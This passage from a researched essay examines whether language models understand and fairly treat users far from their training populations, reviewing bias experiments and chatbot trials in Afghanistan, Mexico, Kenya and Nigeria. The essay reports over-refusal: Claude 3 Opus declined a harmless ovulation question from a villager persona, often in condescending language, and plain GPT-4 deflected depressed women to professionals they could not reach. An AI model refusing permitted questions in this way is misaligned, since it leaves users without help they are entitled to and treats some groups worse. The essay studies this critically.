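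Whether a sign of distress is obvious depends partly on who reads it. A neighbour in Harare may immediately recognise that a woman's *kufungisisa* (Shona for "thinking too much") has become dangerous, while a model trained mostly on English may treat it as ordinary worry. If so, making models better at responding to obvious crises will help most where people describe a crisis in terms the model recognises. Clinicians in Harare could test this by writing conversations in which the danger is plain to them, then comparing how often models recognise it in those conversations and in the American ones.

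### Asking what the problem is

Psychiatrists address the category fallacy by asking the patient. Since 2013 the DSM has included the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions that a clinician can use with anyone. The clinician asks how the patient would describe the problem to family or friends, what troubles her most about it and what she thinks is causing it. Later questions cover what makes it better or worse, what she has tried, what has kept her from getting help and what kind of help she wants now.

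A chatbot could ask the tired woman how she would explain her trouble to her sister. She might reply that she has been thinking too much since her husband died, or that her chest hurts whenever she climbs the hill. The model doesn't need to guess her nationality to ask this, and the question would work just as well with the divorced man. It also avoids stereotyping her based on her group's average, since two women from the same village can give different answers.

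A chatbot can't ask someone 16 questions when they may be having a heart attack or planning suicide. It would have to ask about immediate danger first and save most of the others for later. The model also has to interpret the answers, and if it doesn't know what *kufungisisa* means, an answer that repeats the word may not help.

Some people will not want to answer. In their review, Kaiser and colleagues describe a belief in some Buddhist communities that everyone suffers, so nobody should talk about their own problems. A chatbot could borrow a less intrusive set of questions from the interviewers in Yangon. They asked people which of the tasks that locals do for themselves, their families and their community had become difficult in the past four weeks.

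## Experiments that change who the user appears to be

If a chatbot asks the tired woman how she would explain her trouble to her sister, her reply will also reveal things like how well she writes English and perhaps where she lives. These demographic cues, or signs of who a user is, could help a model understand her, but they could also lead it to give her a worse answer than it gives somebody else.

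To find out whether a model answers differently depending on who the user appears to be, researchers send it the same question many times and change only the cue about the user. For example, they might ask whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, first with a note that the user's name is Tyrone and then with another name. If the average answer differs over many repeats, the cue must be the cause. Economists have tested employers the same way, by sending them job applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

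Researchers usually choose questions for these experiments whose correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, a professor and a fisherman should both be told that nuclear bombs release much of their energy as heat.

### Claude, GPT-4 and Llama in 2024

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, with a short biography of the user before each question. One user was Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston, and another was an astrophysicist from Mumbai who wrote imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, had little schooling, as did Alexei, who lived in a Russian village and wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars.

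Accuracy was lowest for Alexei, the less educated non-native speaker. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography.

Country alone mattered little for educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about equally accurate for doctoral students from the United States, Iran and China. Claude was less accurate for the Iranian students. But on questions about misconceptions, it scored 81 to 82 percent for the Chinese students and 78 percent when given no biography, which does not fit a steady decline in accuracy with distance from the United States.

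The researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in schooling, one pair for an American and one for an Iranian. The table shows how each model did on the science questions.

| User's biography (percent correct) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
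| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 4 points with the less educated American's biography and 26 with the less educated Iranian's, so little schooling and a foreign country did far more harm together than separately. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama 3 did badly with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text may have distracted it regardless of whom the text described.

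Refusals explain part of Claude's loss, because they could not count as correct answers. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.61 percent with no biography and 3.01 percent for less educated Americans. When a villager asked what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude said the question was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and cars, and suggested another subject. It gave other users the correct answer. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users and under 1 percent of its refusals to educated users.

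Some of the strangest replies suggest that Claude mistook the biography for a role to play, like the persona prompts in value surveys, and answered as Alexei might instead of answering him. When asked how to beat inflation, it said in broken English that people in its village did not worry about such matters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also concede that their biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and that people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

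### What later models do

These three models are now several generations old, although the MIT Media Lab's 2026 announcement of the study called them state-of-the-art. Studies of later models, which used other designs, suggest that outright refusals have become rare. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of the time, with higher rates in Swahili (1.5 percent) and Zulu (2 percent). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. But the only cue to who was asking was the language of the question, so a model might still refuse somebody who mentioned a village and little schooling.

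*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused harmless requests for advice, whatever the user's identity, but that their tone varied with it. GPT-4's advice scored 0.74 on a measure of positive sentiment for older men born in the United States, and about 0.62 for younger men.

Developers run similar tests, but these can be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes one in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. Another model checks whether the replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, where 0 means no difference, and OpenAI found no meaningful change from the two previous versions. The test covers only gender and uses only names, so it doesn't measure how the model treats a Kenyan or somebody who left school at twelve.

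### Earlier conversations and dialect

A user who never mentions her background may still reveal it through how she writes. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations from PRISM and placed each one before a fixed question. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and each required a yes-or-no answer or a number. They tested Qwen3 and a larger version of Llama 3 than the one in the 2024 study.

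In some of the five subjects, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men. Age, religion and region of birth made a difference about as often. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to most non-white groups than to white users with the same qualifications. They were also more likely to tell most non-white users than white users to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

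These differences were common but often small. The largest average gap in salary was just over $400. With about 8,000 conversations, a statistical test can detect a slight change in the probability of a yes. Kearney and colleagues also picked the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, where a slight influence has the most effect. They measured whether a model was consistent, not whether it was correct, so they can't say which group got better medical advice.

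*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users stating their identity with users signaling it only through dialect. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, responded to 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he said nothing about himself but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

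Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When dialect signaled the man's race instead, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers a model's safety training, while dialect does not.

But the paper's own counts suggest that most of the increase in refusals came from including a biography at all, and that saying the user was Black added to it. Only 38 of the 1,743 replies classed as refusals declined on grounds of policy. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a fairly sensible response to half a sentence. Gemma evaded 95 of about 2,200 prompts in standard English with no biography, compared with 630 from the man who said he was Black and an average of 424 from the men who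 said they were white or Singaporean. Writing in African American English did not reduce evasions (116), but writing in Singapore English did (16).

### When different cues give different answers

Each of these studies treats its cues as signs of a group. If a first name, a dialect and a plain statement all indicate that a user is Black, they should change the model's answers in roughly the same way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and the law. They ran GPT-5.2 and two small models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and compared Black with white users and men with women in an American setting. The cues were first names, stated identities, African American English, and earlier conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment.

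For every prompt, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated the shifts across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same prompts in the same proportions. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue. African American English was the least like the other cues, at 0.49. So the type of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the user's race did.

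A correlation of 0.98 does not mean that the models treated Black and white users equally, because correlation ignores constant differences. If a model's only change were to recommend a salary $5,000 lower to every Black user, the correlation would still be perfect. The prompts were also more alike within one type of cue than across types. Changing "Black" to "white" alters one word, whereas switching to dialect rewrites the whole question, so it is unsurprising that the answers changed more.

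Comparing average outcomes avoids the first problem, and the results are more damaging to studies that use one cue. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of them, Black users got significantly higher outcomes (such as a larger salary) than white users under at least one cue and significantly lower outcomes under another. Results for gender also reversed between cues in eight of the nine. A researcher who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32 percent of the time. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model favours Black or white users, even if neither made a calculation error.

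One reason is that models often don't recognise the group a cue is supposed to indicate. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified 99 percent of those whose prompt said they were Black, but only 9 to 36 percent from names, depending on the list, 10 percent from dialect, and under 2 percent from earlier conversations. The differences Kearney and colleagues found may therefore have had more to do with what people talked about, or how, than with the models inferring who they were.

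Cues also change a prompt's wording in ways unrelated to identity. Prompts in African American English scored as easier to read, and prompts with an earlier conversation scored as harder. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and subject. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, but the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models.

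A finding from one cue may therefore reflect how the user writes rather than who they are. Alexei's biography combines broken English, little schooling, a village, fishing and Russia, and Claude may have reacted to any of them. If it reacted to the broken English, a Russian villager with a good translator would have had no trouble, but a Boston neuroscientist typing carelessly on her phone might have. Researchers would have to vary these features one at a time to find the cause.

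An effect of wording can still harm a group. If less educated foreigners usually write the way Alexei does, a model that responds badly to such writing will usually respond badly to them, whether or not they say who they are. The amount of harm depends on how many of them write that way, and researchers can't learn that from an invented biography.

The models may still take identity into account. When the prompt and reading difficulty were the same, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,200 more to users it guessed were Black than to those it guessed were white. The two small models differed in the same direction, by a few hundred dollars.

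Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using 10.5 million responses from seven models. They compared six cues to a user's gender, race or age on eight tasks, which made 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the developer's hidden instructions produced a significant difference between groups in only one combination, real earlier conversations in nine, and users' own statements about themselves in 20.

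Weeber and colleagues found that the models' answers under different cues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96. This is consistent with the figure of 0.66, because they correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts. A model that recommends seeing a doctor about chest pain but not about a paper cut will do so under almost any cue, so its answers correlate highly even if the cues move them in different directions.

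They suggest that users' statements about themselves have a large effect because the model assumes the user wants them taken into account. A human adviser would probably assume the same, since people seldom mention their age or race to a doctor for no reason. An experiment based only on such statements may therefore exaggerate how differently a model treats people in ordinary use. They regard earlier conversations as the most realistic cue, though these conversations also differ in topic.

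### Misunderstanding and unequal treatment

A chatbot can understand a user and still give her a poor reply. Suppose a woman whose husband has just died says she is tired and her chest feels heavy. The model may mistake her symptoms for a cold. Or it may correctly infer that she is grieving, or that her heart needs checking, but give her a shorter or vaguer answer than it would give a doctor's wife in Boston.

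These experiments mainly detect unequal treatment. Claude 3 Opus told other users when ovulation occurs, so ignorance of biology doesn't explain why it refused to tell the villager. If a test counts only correct answers, a refusal can look like ignorance. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the model scored 10 to 15 percentage points below its predecessors on two medical tests, but matched or beat them once the researchers left out the questions it had refused.

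Misunderstanding a user and treating him worse are not always separate problems. Claude apparently also inferred that the villager could not want a technical answer, although he had just asked for one. That mistake about what he needed led to worse treatment. But the villager was not a real person who could say what he wanted, so the experiment can't show how often Claude made such mistakes.

Equal answers don't prove equal understanding. A model that told everyone with a heavy chest to see a doctor would pass these tests, even if it never noticed that some of them were bereaved. It can also be right to answer users differently. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea are signs of a heart attack in many women, but may not be an emergency for most men. A model that sent more women than men with these symptoms to hospital could fail a test of equal treatment because it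 understood this difference.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) came closer to measuring understanding. The study took real requests for writing help that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. Another model rated the replies of 34 freely downloadable models from 1 to 5. The rating model also had a fluent translation of the original request, so a reply could lose marks for missing what the user had meant. No prompt stated the user's nationality or schooling.

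Less fluent requests got worse replies. Each step up a four-point fluency scale raised the reply's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect of fluency, compared with about 0.21 points for making a model ten times larger. Spelling and how fully the request developed its ideas mattered more than grammar or vocabulary. This looks more like misunderstanding than discrimination, although some of the clumsy translations may have left out details that no reader could have recovered. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

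Researchers could distinguish unequal treatment from misunderstanding by collecting real messages from people who later explain what they had felt and needed. They could give a model each message several times, each time with a different cue about who the user is, and ask it to infer what the person felt and needed and then write a reply. If the inferences were equally accurate with every cue but the replies got worse with some, the model would be treating people unequally. If the inferences were less accurate for messages from some populations even with no cue added, the model would be misunderstanding them. This test would not settle every case, because a model may not act on the inference it states.

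The two problems also need different remedies. If a model has not learned what *kufungisisa* means, it needs training on the term, perhaps with material from clinicians in Harare. More training on ovulation would not have made Claude 3 Opus more helpful to the villager.

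## Trials with users far from the training populations

An invented villager can't get better or worse. To find out whether a chatbot helps people, researchers have to give it to real users and measure how they are doing afterwards. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot, and the effect is

average change with the chatbot − average change without it

The second part matters because people tend to sign up for help when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway.

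Trials give the most direct evidence of whether a model helps, but little evidence of how. Suppose the tired woman is less anxious a week after talking to a chatbot. The model may have inferred that she was grieving, or it may have inferred nothing about her and just been patient and polite. She may have benefited from spending an hour putting her troubles into words, or from advice about sleep that the model gives everyone. The trial's results would show the same success in each case.

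### A trial with Afghan women

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 60 women living in Afghanistan in January 2024. Twenty chatted for an hour with GPT-4, which had no special instructions. Another 20 chatted with a "supportive listener", which was GPT-4 instructed to be warm and non-judgmental, use simple English, and avoid pushy questions or anything that might stir up traumatic memories. The last 20 went on a waiting list. All the women filled in a scale of anxiety and depression before the chat and again a week after it. The scale runs from 0 to 42, and higher scores are worse.

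| Group | Score before | Score a week after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | 0.47 (better) |
| Plain GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | 0.57 (worse) |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | 0.30 (worse, could be chance) |

The effect size is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. The supportive listener's group improved by 2.60 points while the waiting-list group worsened by 1.65, so the estimated effect is 4.25 points.

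Plain GPT-4 seems to have done harm, and Sahab and colleagues suggest its colder replies were the reason. When women told it they were depressed, it said it couldn't provide the help they needed and told them to talk to a mental health professional or someone they trusted. Afghanistan had about one psychiatrist for every 430,000 people in 2016, and many Afghans disapprove of sharing problems even with friends and family, so a woman there might have neither. The supportive listener also recommended a professional, but it comforted the women first and offered to keep talking.

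The harm is less certain than it looks in the table. The waiting-list group also got worse, and finished within 0.3 points of the group that appeared to be harmed. The group that started with the best scores got worse and the one that started with the worst scores improved, which is partly what chance would produce. The evidence that the supportive listener helped is stronger, because its group finished more than three points below both of the others. But with 20 women in each group, a few unusually good or bad weeks could change the result a lot.

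The women also rated the chatbots' empathy on a scale from −24 to 24. They gave the supportive listener 13.0 for understanding them and plain GPT-4 12.9. The chatbots' ratings differed only for how well they responded to the women's feelings, with 12.0 for the supportive listener and 7.4 for plain GPT-4. So two chatbots that seemed equally understanding had quite different results. Feeling understood doesn't prove that the model inferred anything correctly, but both chatbots ran on the same model and presumably had much the same ability to do so.

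Neither chatbot could remember earlier messages in the same conversation, because the researchers had left out memory for privacy and comfort. The supportive listener therefore couldn't build an understanding of a woman's life over the hour. Any help it gave came mainly from how it answered her latest message.

However, the people who designed it understood something about the users, and much of the understanding in this trial may have come from whoever wrote the instructions. Two of the researchers are Afghans, and they tested the replies for tone and sensitivity. The instructions also drew on research into chatbots for survivors of domestic violence.

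### Who could take part

An agency advertised the Afghan trial on its online job portal, and 2,293 people registered. The researchers excluded 736 for being men, 513 for incomplete answers and 479 for scoring too high on well-being and confidence, and they removed some duplicate registrations and people living abroad. They also excluded 184 for lacking English and 185 for having less than a high-school education. That left 117 women, from whom the researchers drew the 60 at random.

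The requirements for English and schooling therefore removed 369 people, more than three times the number who qualified. Some of the 369 might have failed the well-being test anyway. Every woman who took part was a student or a graduate, and 50 of the 60 were between 18 and 27. Each also needed an email address and an internet-connected phone or computer. The 2,293 did not include women who could not read the advertisement.

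Participants lived under Taliban restrictions that few people who write on the English-language web have experienced. But they could describe their lives in English, which models handle best, and their schooling probably made their writing easier to interpret. The trial provides no evidence about people who are far from the training populations in all three ways, such as a widow who speaks only Pashto and never went to school.

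The researchers used English because GPT-4 handled it better than Dari or Pashto. They acknowledge that people often express emotions more naturally in their native language, so using English may have limited what the women said and how well the chatbot understood it. Excluding people whom the model is likely to understand badly may make a trial safer for its participants, but the trial then can't measure how badly the model would have done with the people it excluded.

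### Other trials, and what they can isolate

Few trials have involved users far from the training populations. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of mental-health chatbots published between 2017 and 2025 and found only one set in Africa. About a quarter of the studies adapted the chatbot to its users' culture, and most used only English. The review included only papers available in English, so it may have missed some.

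Lebese and Tsibolane conclude that a chatbot must be adapted to a culture to be effective. Their example is a chatbot for elderly Thais that used Buddhist principles and local idioms, which improved trust. Their conclusion is plausible, but greater trust doesn't show that the chatbot helped its users. A better test would be to give some Thais the adapted version and others a plain translation, then compare how much each group benefited.

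One earlier trial suggests a chatbot can help people far from where it was made. URC's *Vitalk Chatbot Helps Improve Malawi Health Workers' Mental Health* reports on an eight-week trial with 1,584 people in Malawi. Vitalk, a chatbot developed in Brazil, reduced anxiety, depression and burnout among health workers more than passive online resources did. But health workers have more schooling than most Malawians and probably know the medical vocabulary for distress.

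The largest recent trial took place in Mexico. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 distressed women through Facebook and Instagram, excluding those with graduate degrees or higher household incomes. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, access improved their mental health by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the control group, an effect within the usual range for psychotherapy. Women with access also slept better, missed less work and were 35 percent more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month.

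The women spent an average of only 242 minutes on the app in six months, and fewer than a tenth were still using it at the end. At three months, the researchers randomly extended some women's access, which raised their use by 39 percent but brought no further benefit. Many women kept up habits the app had recommended, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines. The app could have helped mainly by teaching techniques that work for most people, which requires little understanding of each woman. Or the chatbot may have been good at choosing the right exercise for each woman in the first few weeks. Because the control group had no app, we can't tell from this trial which explanation is right.

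*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) tested the effect of language models separately from the rest of an app. For seven weeks, 81 people used a nutrition chatbot. One group's chatbot followed fixed rules to comment on their food diaries. A second group's used a language model to reword those comments, and a third group's also offered counselling from a language model. The language models had little or no effect on diet, emotional well-being or how much people used the chatbot. With about 27 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it is a useful warning against crediting the AI with everything an app achieves.

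Trials in different countries can't yet show whether models help some populations more than others. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 English-speaking American adults who used a chatbot called Ash. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, about three times the effect in Mexico. But the study had no control group, so its figure includes any improvement that would have happened without Ash, which the Mexican figure excludes. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes Ash. A fair comparison would require running the same trial in both populations.

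### Help through a local professional

A model can also advise someone who already knows the patient's language and circumstances. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult for its clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship and see most of the patients. GPT-4o checks their notes in the background as they type. Green means no concerns, yellow means the model has advice, and red means the officer has to read the alert before continuing. The model's instructions include Kenyan medical guidelines and details about Penda's clinics.

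The patient never deals with the model. If a woman in Nairobi says her chest is heavy, the officer can see how she is breathing, ask about her family and judge whether she can pay for a test. The model only has to flag it if the officer forgot to take her blood pressure. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who used a stethoscope and heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri did the examination herself, but she credits the tool with helping her catch something she would have missed on any other day.

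Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

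A randomised trial at Penda had a similar result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, though the range of uncertainty included the possibility of no effect. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

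The tool may still be useful despite this null result. Few patients at Penda do badly even without it, and the researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool also cost only four cents per patient. But the result rules out a large benefit at these clinics over two weeks, despite the better notes.

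An experiment in Nigeria suggests why health workers' notes can improve more than the care they give. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Kano examine patients, write a care plan for each, and then revise it after reading a model's comments. A physician examined and treated the same patients, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Other physicians judged some of the plans from the written notes alone.

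The health workers liked the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. The physicians who had only the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Among laboratory tests that would have come back negative, the model led health workers to order fewer for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections.

A person or model that reads only a patient's notes can tell whether a plan fits the notes, but not whether the notes leave out what was wrong with the patient. The physicians who counted errors in the first Penda study also worked from records, so that study may have overestimated how much the patients gained.

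The Nigerian results also weaken the idea that a local professional will filter out bad advice. The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

At Penda, the problem was more often that officers disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in only a fifth of cases, and the experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72 percent. Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes, such as a mother being unable to pay for a test.

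Farming trials could show more clearly what a person between the chatbot and the user adds. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate, 2026) describes a design that randomly assigns 317 villages to three groups. In one, government farm advisers learn to use a chatbot called FarmerChat. In another, they also introduce it to the farmers. The third is a control group. If farmers do just as well when only the advisers have the chatbot, the advisers may be supplying most of the local understanding.

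Farming trials can also measure outcomes that don't depend on how people describe their feelings. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned trial in 600 Kenyan villages that will measure yields and household income. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, in the same registry, covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, where farmers can use the tool in the local language. A harvest can still fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, which is one reason these trials need so many villages.

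### Asking instead of knowing

A model may not need to understand someone beforehand if it asks about her situation and uses her answers. She knows whether her husband has died and how far away the clinic is, and training text could not contain these facts. The same few questions, similar to those in the Cultural Formulation Interview, could work in any country. If this is right, a developer could help people far from the training populations without first collecting text from all of them.

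Advice depends heavily on facts only the user can supply. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kempermann and colleagues in which evaluators rated health advice for highly vulnerable users 5 out of 7, but rated the same advice 3 out of 7 once they took the users' circumstances into account.

Models also seem fairly good at noticing questions that nobody has asked. At Penda, the largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32 percent. In early testing, the model flagged so many missing details that the clinics had to make it more lenient, because their officers did not have time to record them all. A chatbot has time to ask more questions than a busy clinic does, but its users may not have the patience to answer them.

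The Nigerian experiment, however, provides some evidence that better information about symptoms is not enough. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted instead of the health worker's, its advice improved, but this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Perhaps the model could not interpret the symptoms correctly for a patient in Kano. The test is imperfect because the model worked from a written list and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

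The supportive listener in Afghanistan is a different kind of counterexample, because it appears to have helped people while instructed to avoid personal questions. Asking less may sometimes be better when someone needs comfort, but a person whose chest feels heavy needs someone to find out when the feeling started.

None of these trials compared a chatbot that asks questions before advising with one that doesn't. A trial could give each user one of four versions of the same model. One version would ask questions first, another would start with a briefing written by local people, a third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. If asking can replace prior understanding, the briefing should make little difference to a model that already asks. The answer could differ between Ohio and rural Kenya, so the trial would have to run in both.

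### When asking fails

A chatbot's questions don't help if the user can't answer them. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated patients to test health chatbots designed for people in India and South Africa, most of whom don't speak English as a first language and have limited medical knowledge. One simulated patient can describe his medicines only vaguely. Repeating the question won't help a real person in his position, but asking for a photograph of the packet might. Users may also be asking for someone else, and a daughter can't always say what her mother's chest pain feels like. In another study, about one in seven health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot concerned someone the user was caring for.

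A user may also fail to understand the question. When 60 Decibels surveyed farmers who used FarmerChat, a tenth reported problems. Most were technical, but some farmers found the answers too long or complex to follow. They would presumably have the same trouble with a long list of questions. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes several farm-advice projects in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that let people speak to the chatbot. This should help those who find writing hard, but not those who don't know the name of the disease on their maize.

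Shame can make people more or less open with a chatbot. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), a study of answers in Nepali, notes that chatbots appeal to people with sensitive questions because they are anonymous and don't judge. Some people may therefore tell a chatbot what they would not tell a nurse. But a woman who shares a phone may be right to say nothing. The Afghan trial asked participants to confirm that they were somewhere safe before starting, and told them not to disclose sensitive information.

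A model can sometimes help without making the user reveal anything embarrassing. If the tired woman might be pregnant and unmarried, it could list pregnancy among several common causes of tiredness and explain what to do about each. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for menstrual health in Pakistan that bases its answers on material selected by local health experts. Such material could let a woman read about a subject without explaining why she wants to know. A general answer is less precise than one based on her replies, but she may be more likely to read it than to answer an embarrassing question.

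The hardest failure to notice occurs when a user answers honestly and the model misinterprets her answer. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) reports that Argentine workshop participants found that a chatbot responded appropriately to local slang, including "chongueo", for a casual sexual partner, but this is an easy case because Argentines write a great deal online. If a Shona speaker answers that she has *kufungisisa* and the model interprets this as ordinary worry, asking has made things worse, because her answer seems to confirm the misreading and she believes she has explained herself.

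The usual remedy is to repeat back what the user seems to have said and let her correct it. People who find it rude for others to name their feelings might accept a summary of events instead, such as "Your husband died in March and you have slept badly since." Some users will agree with a wrong summary out of politeness, so asking what happened next may be safer than asking whether the summary is right. The model also has to retain the correction, which neither chatbot in the Afghan trial could do.

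## Telling a real gap in understanding from a measurement error

Most claims that models understand some people less well rest on test scores, not on trials. A low score for one country may mean that a model misjudges people there, but it may also mean that the local raters disagreed, that translation changed a question's meaning, or that people in the country have no shared answer to it. Psychologists and anthropologists have tools for checking each possibility, and researchers have begun to use them on language models.

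### Agreement ceilings

Take an invented example. A model picks the majority's answer to 60 percent of the questions in an emotion test for country A and 40 percent for country B, so it seems to understand people in A better. But a fresh rater from A matches the majority 75 percent of the time, and a fresh rater from B only 50 percent. The usual adjustment treats the local rater's figure as an agreement ceiling, the best score the test allows, and divides by it:

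adjusted score = model's match with the majority / fresh local rater's match with the majority

This gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 for A and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 for B. The 20-point gap disappears because in both countries the model does four fifths as well as someone who lives there. The rater must be someone whose vote didn't help decide the majority, because otherwise they will match it too often.

Guessing distorts the ratio, though. If each question has four options, guessing scores 25 percent in both countries. Subtracting 25 from every figure gives (60 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 0.70 for A and (40 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.60 for B, so part of the gap reappears.

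Dividing by the ceiling can also hide a bad test. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) examined older programs that sorted tweets by sentiment in 13 languages. Their scores for Albanian and Spanish were barely better than chance, but the people who had labelled those tweets hardly agreed with one another either. The Spanish result probably wasn't due to a shortage of text, and the study mentions many low-quality Spanish labels. The ratio would look respectable even though the labels were too poor to show whether the program understood Spanish speakers. Asking raters some questions twice helps to find the cause. Raters who contradict themselves were probably careless or confused, but if each rater is consistent and they still differ from one another, they really disagree.

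Real disagreement causes a different problem. Suppose half the people in B are herders who would feel ashamed in some situation, and half are shopkeepers who would feel angry. A local rater who knows nothing else about the person will often be wrong, but a model that has read a herder's own message should do better. The ceiling applies to guesses about an average stranger, whereas the tired woman knows what she feels even if her neighbours would disagree about it.

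A model can score higher than the agreement between the people who labelled its data, so "ceiling" is a misleading name for that agreement. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two people who labelled the same items, each sometimes giving the less likely label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.58 against each other, and a model trained on their labels scored 0.67 against them. The model did better because it gave the more likely label every time.

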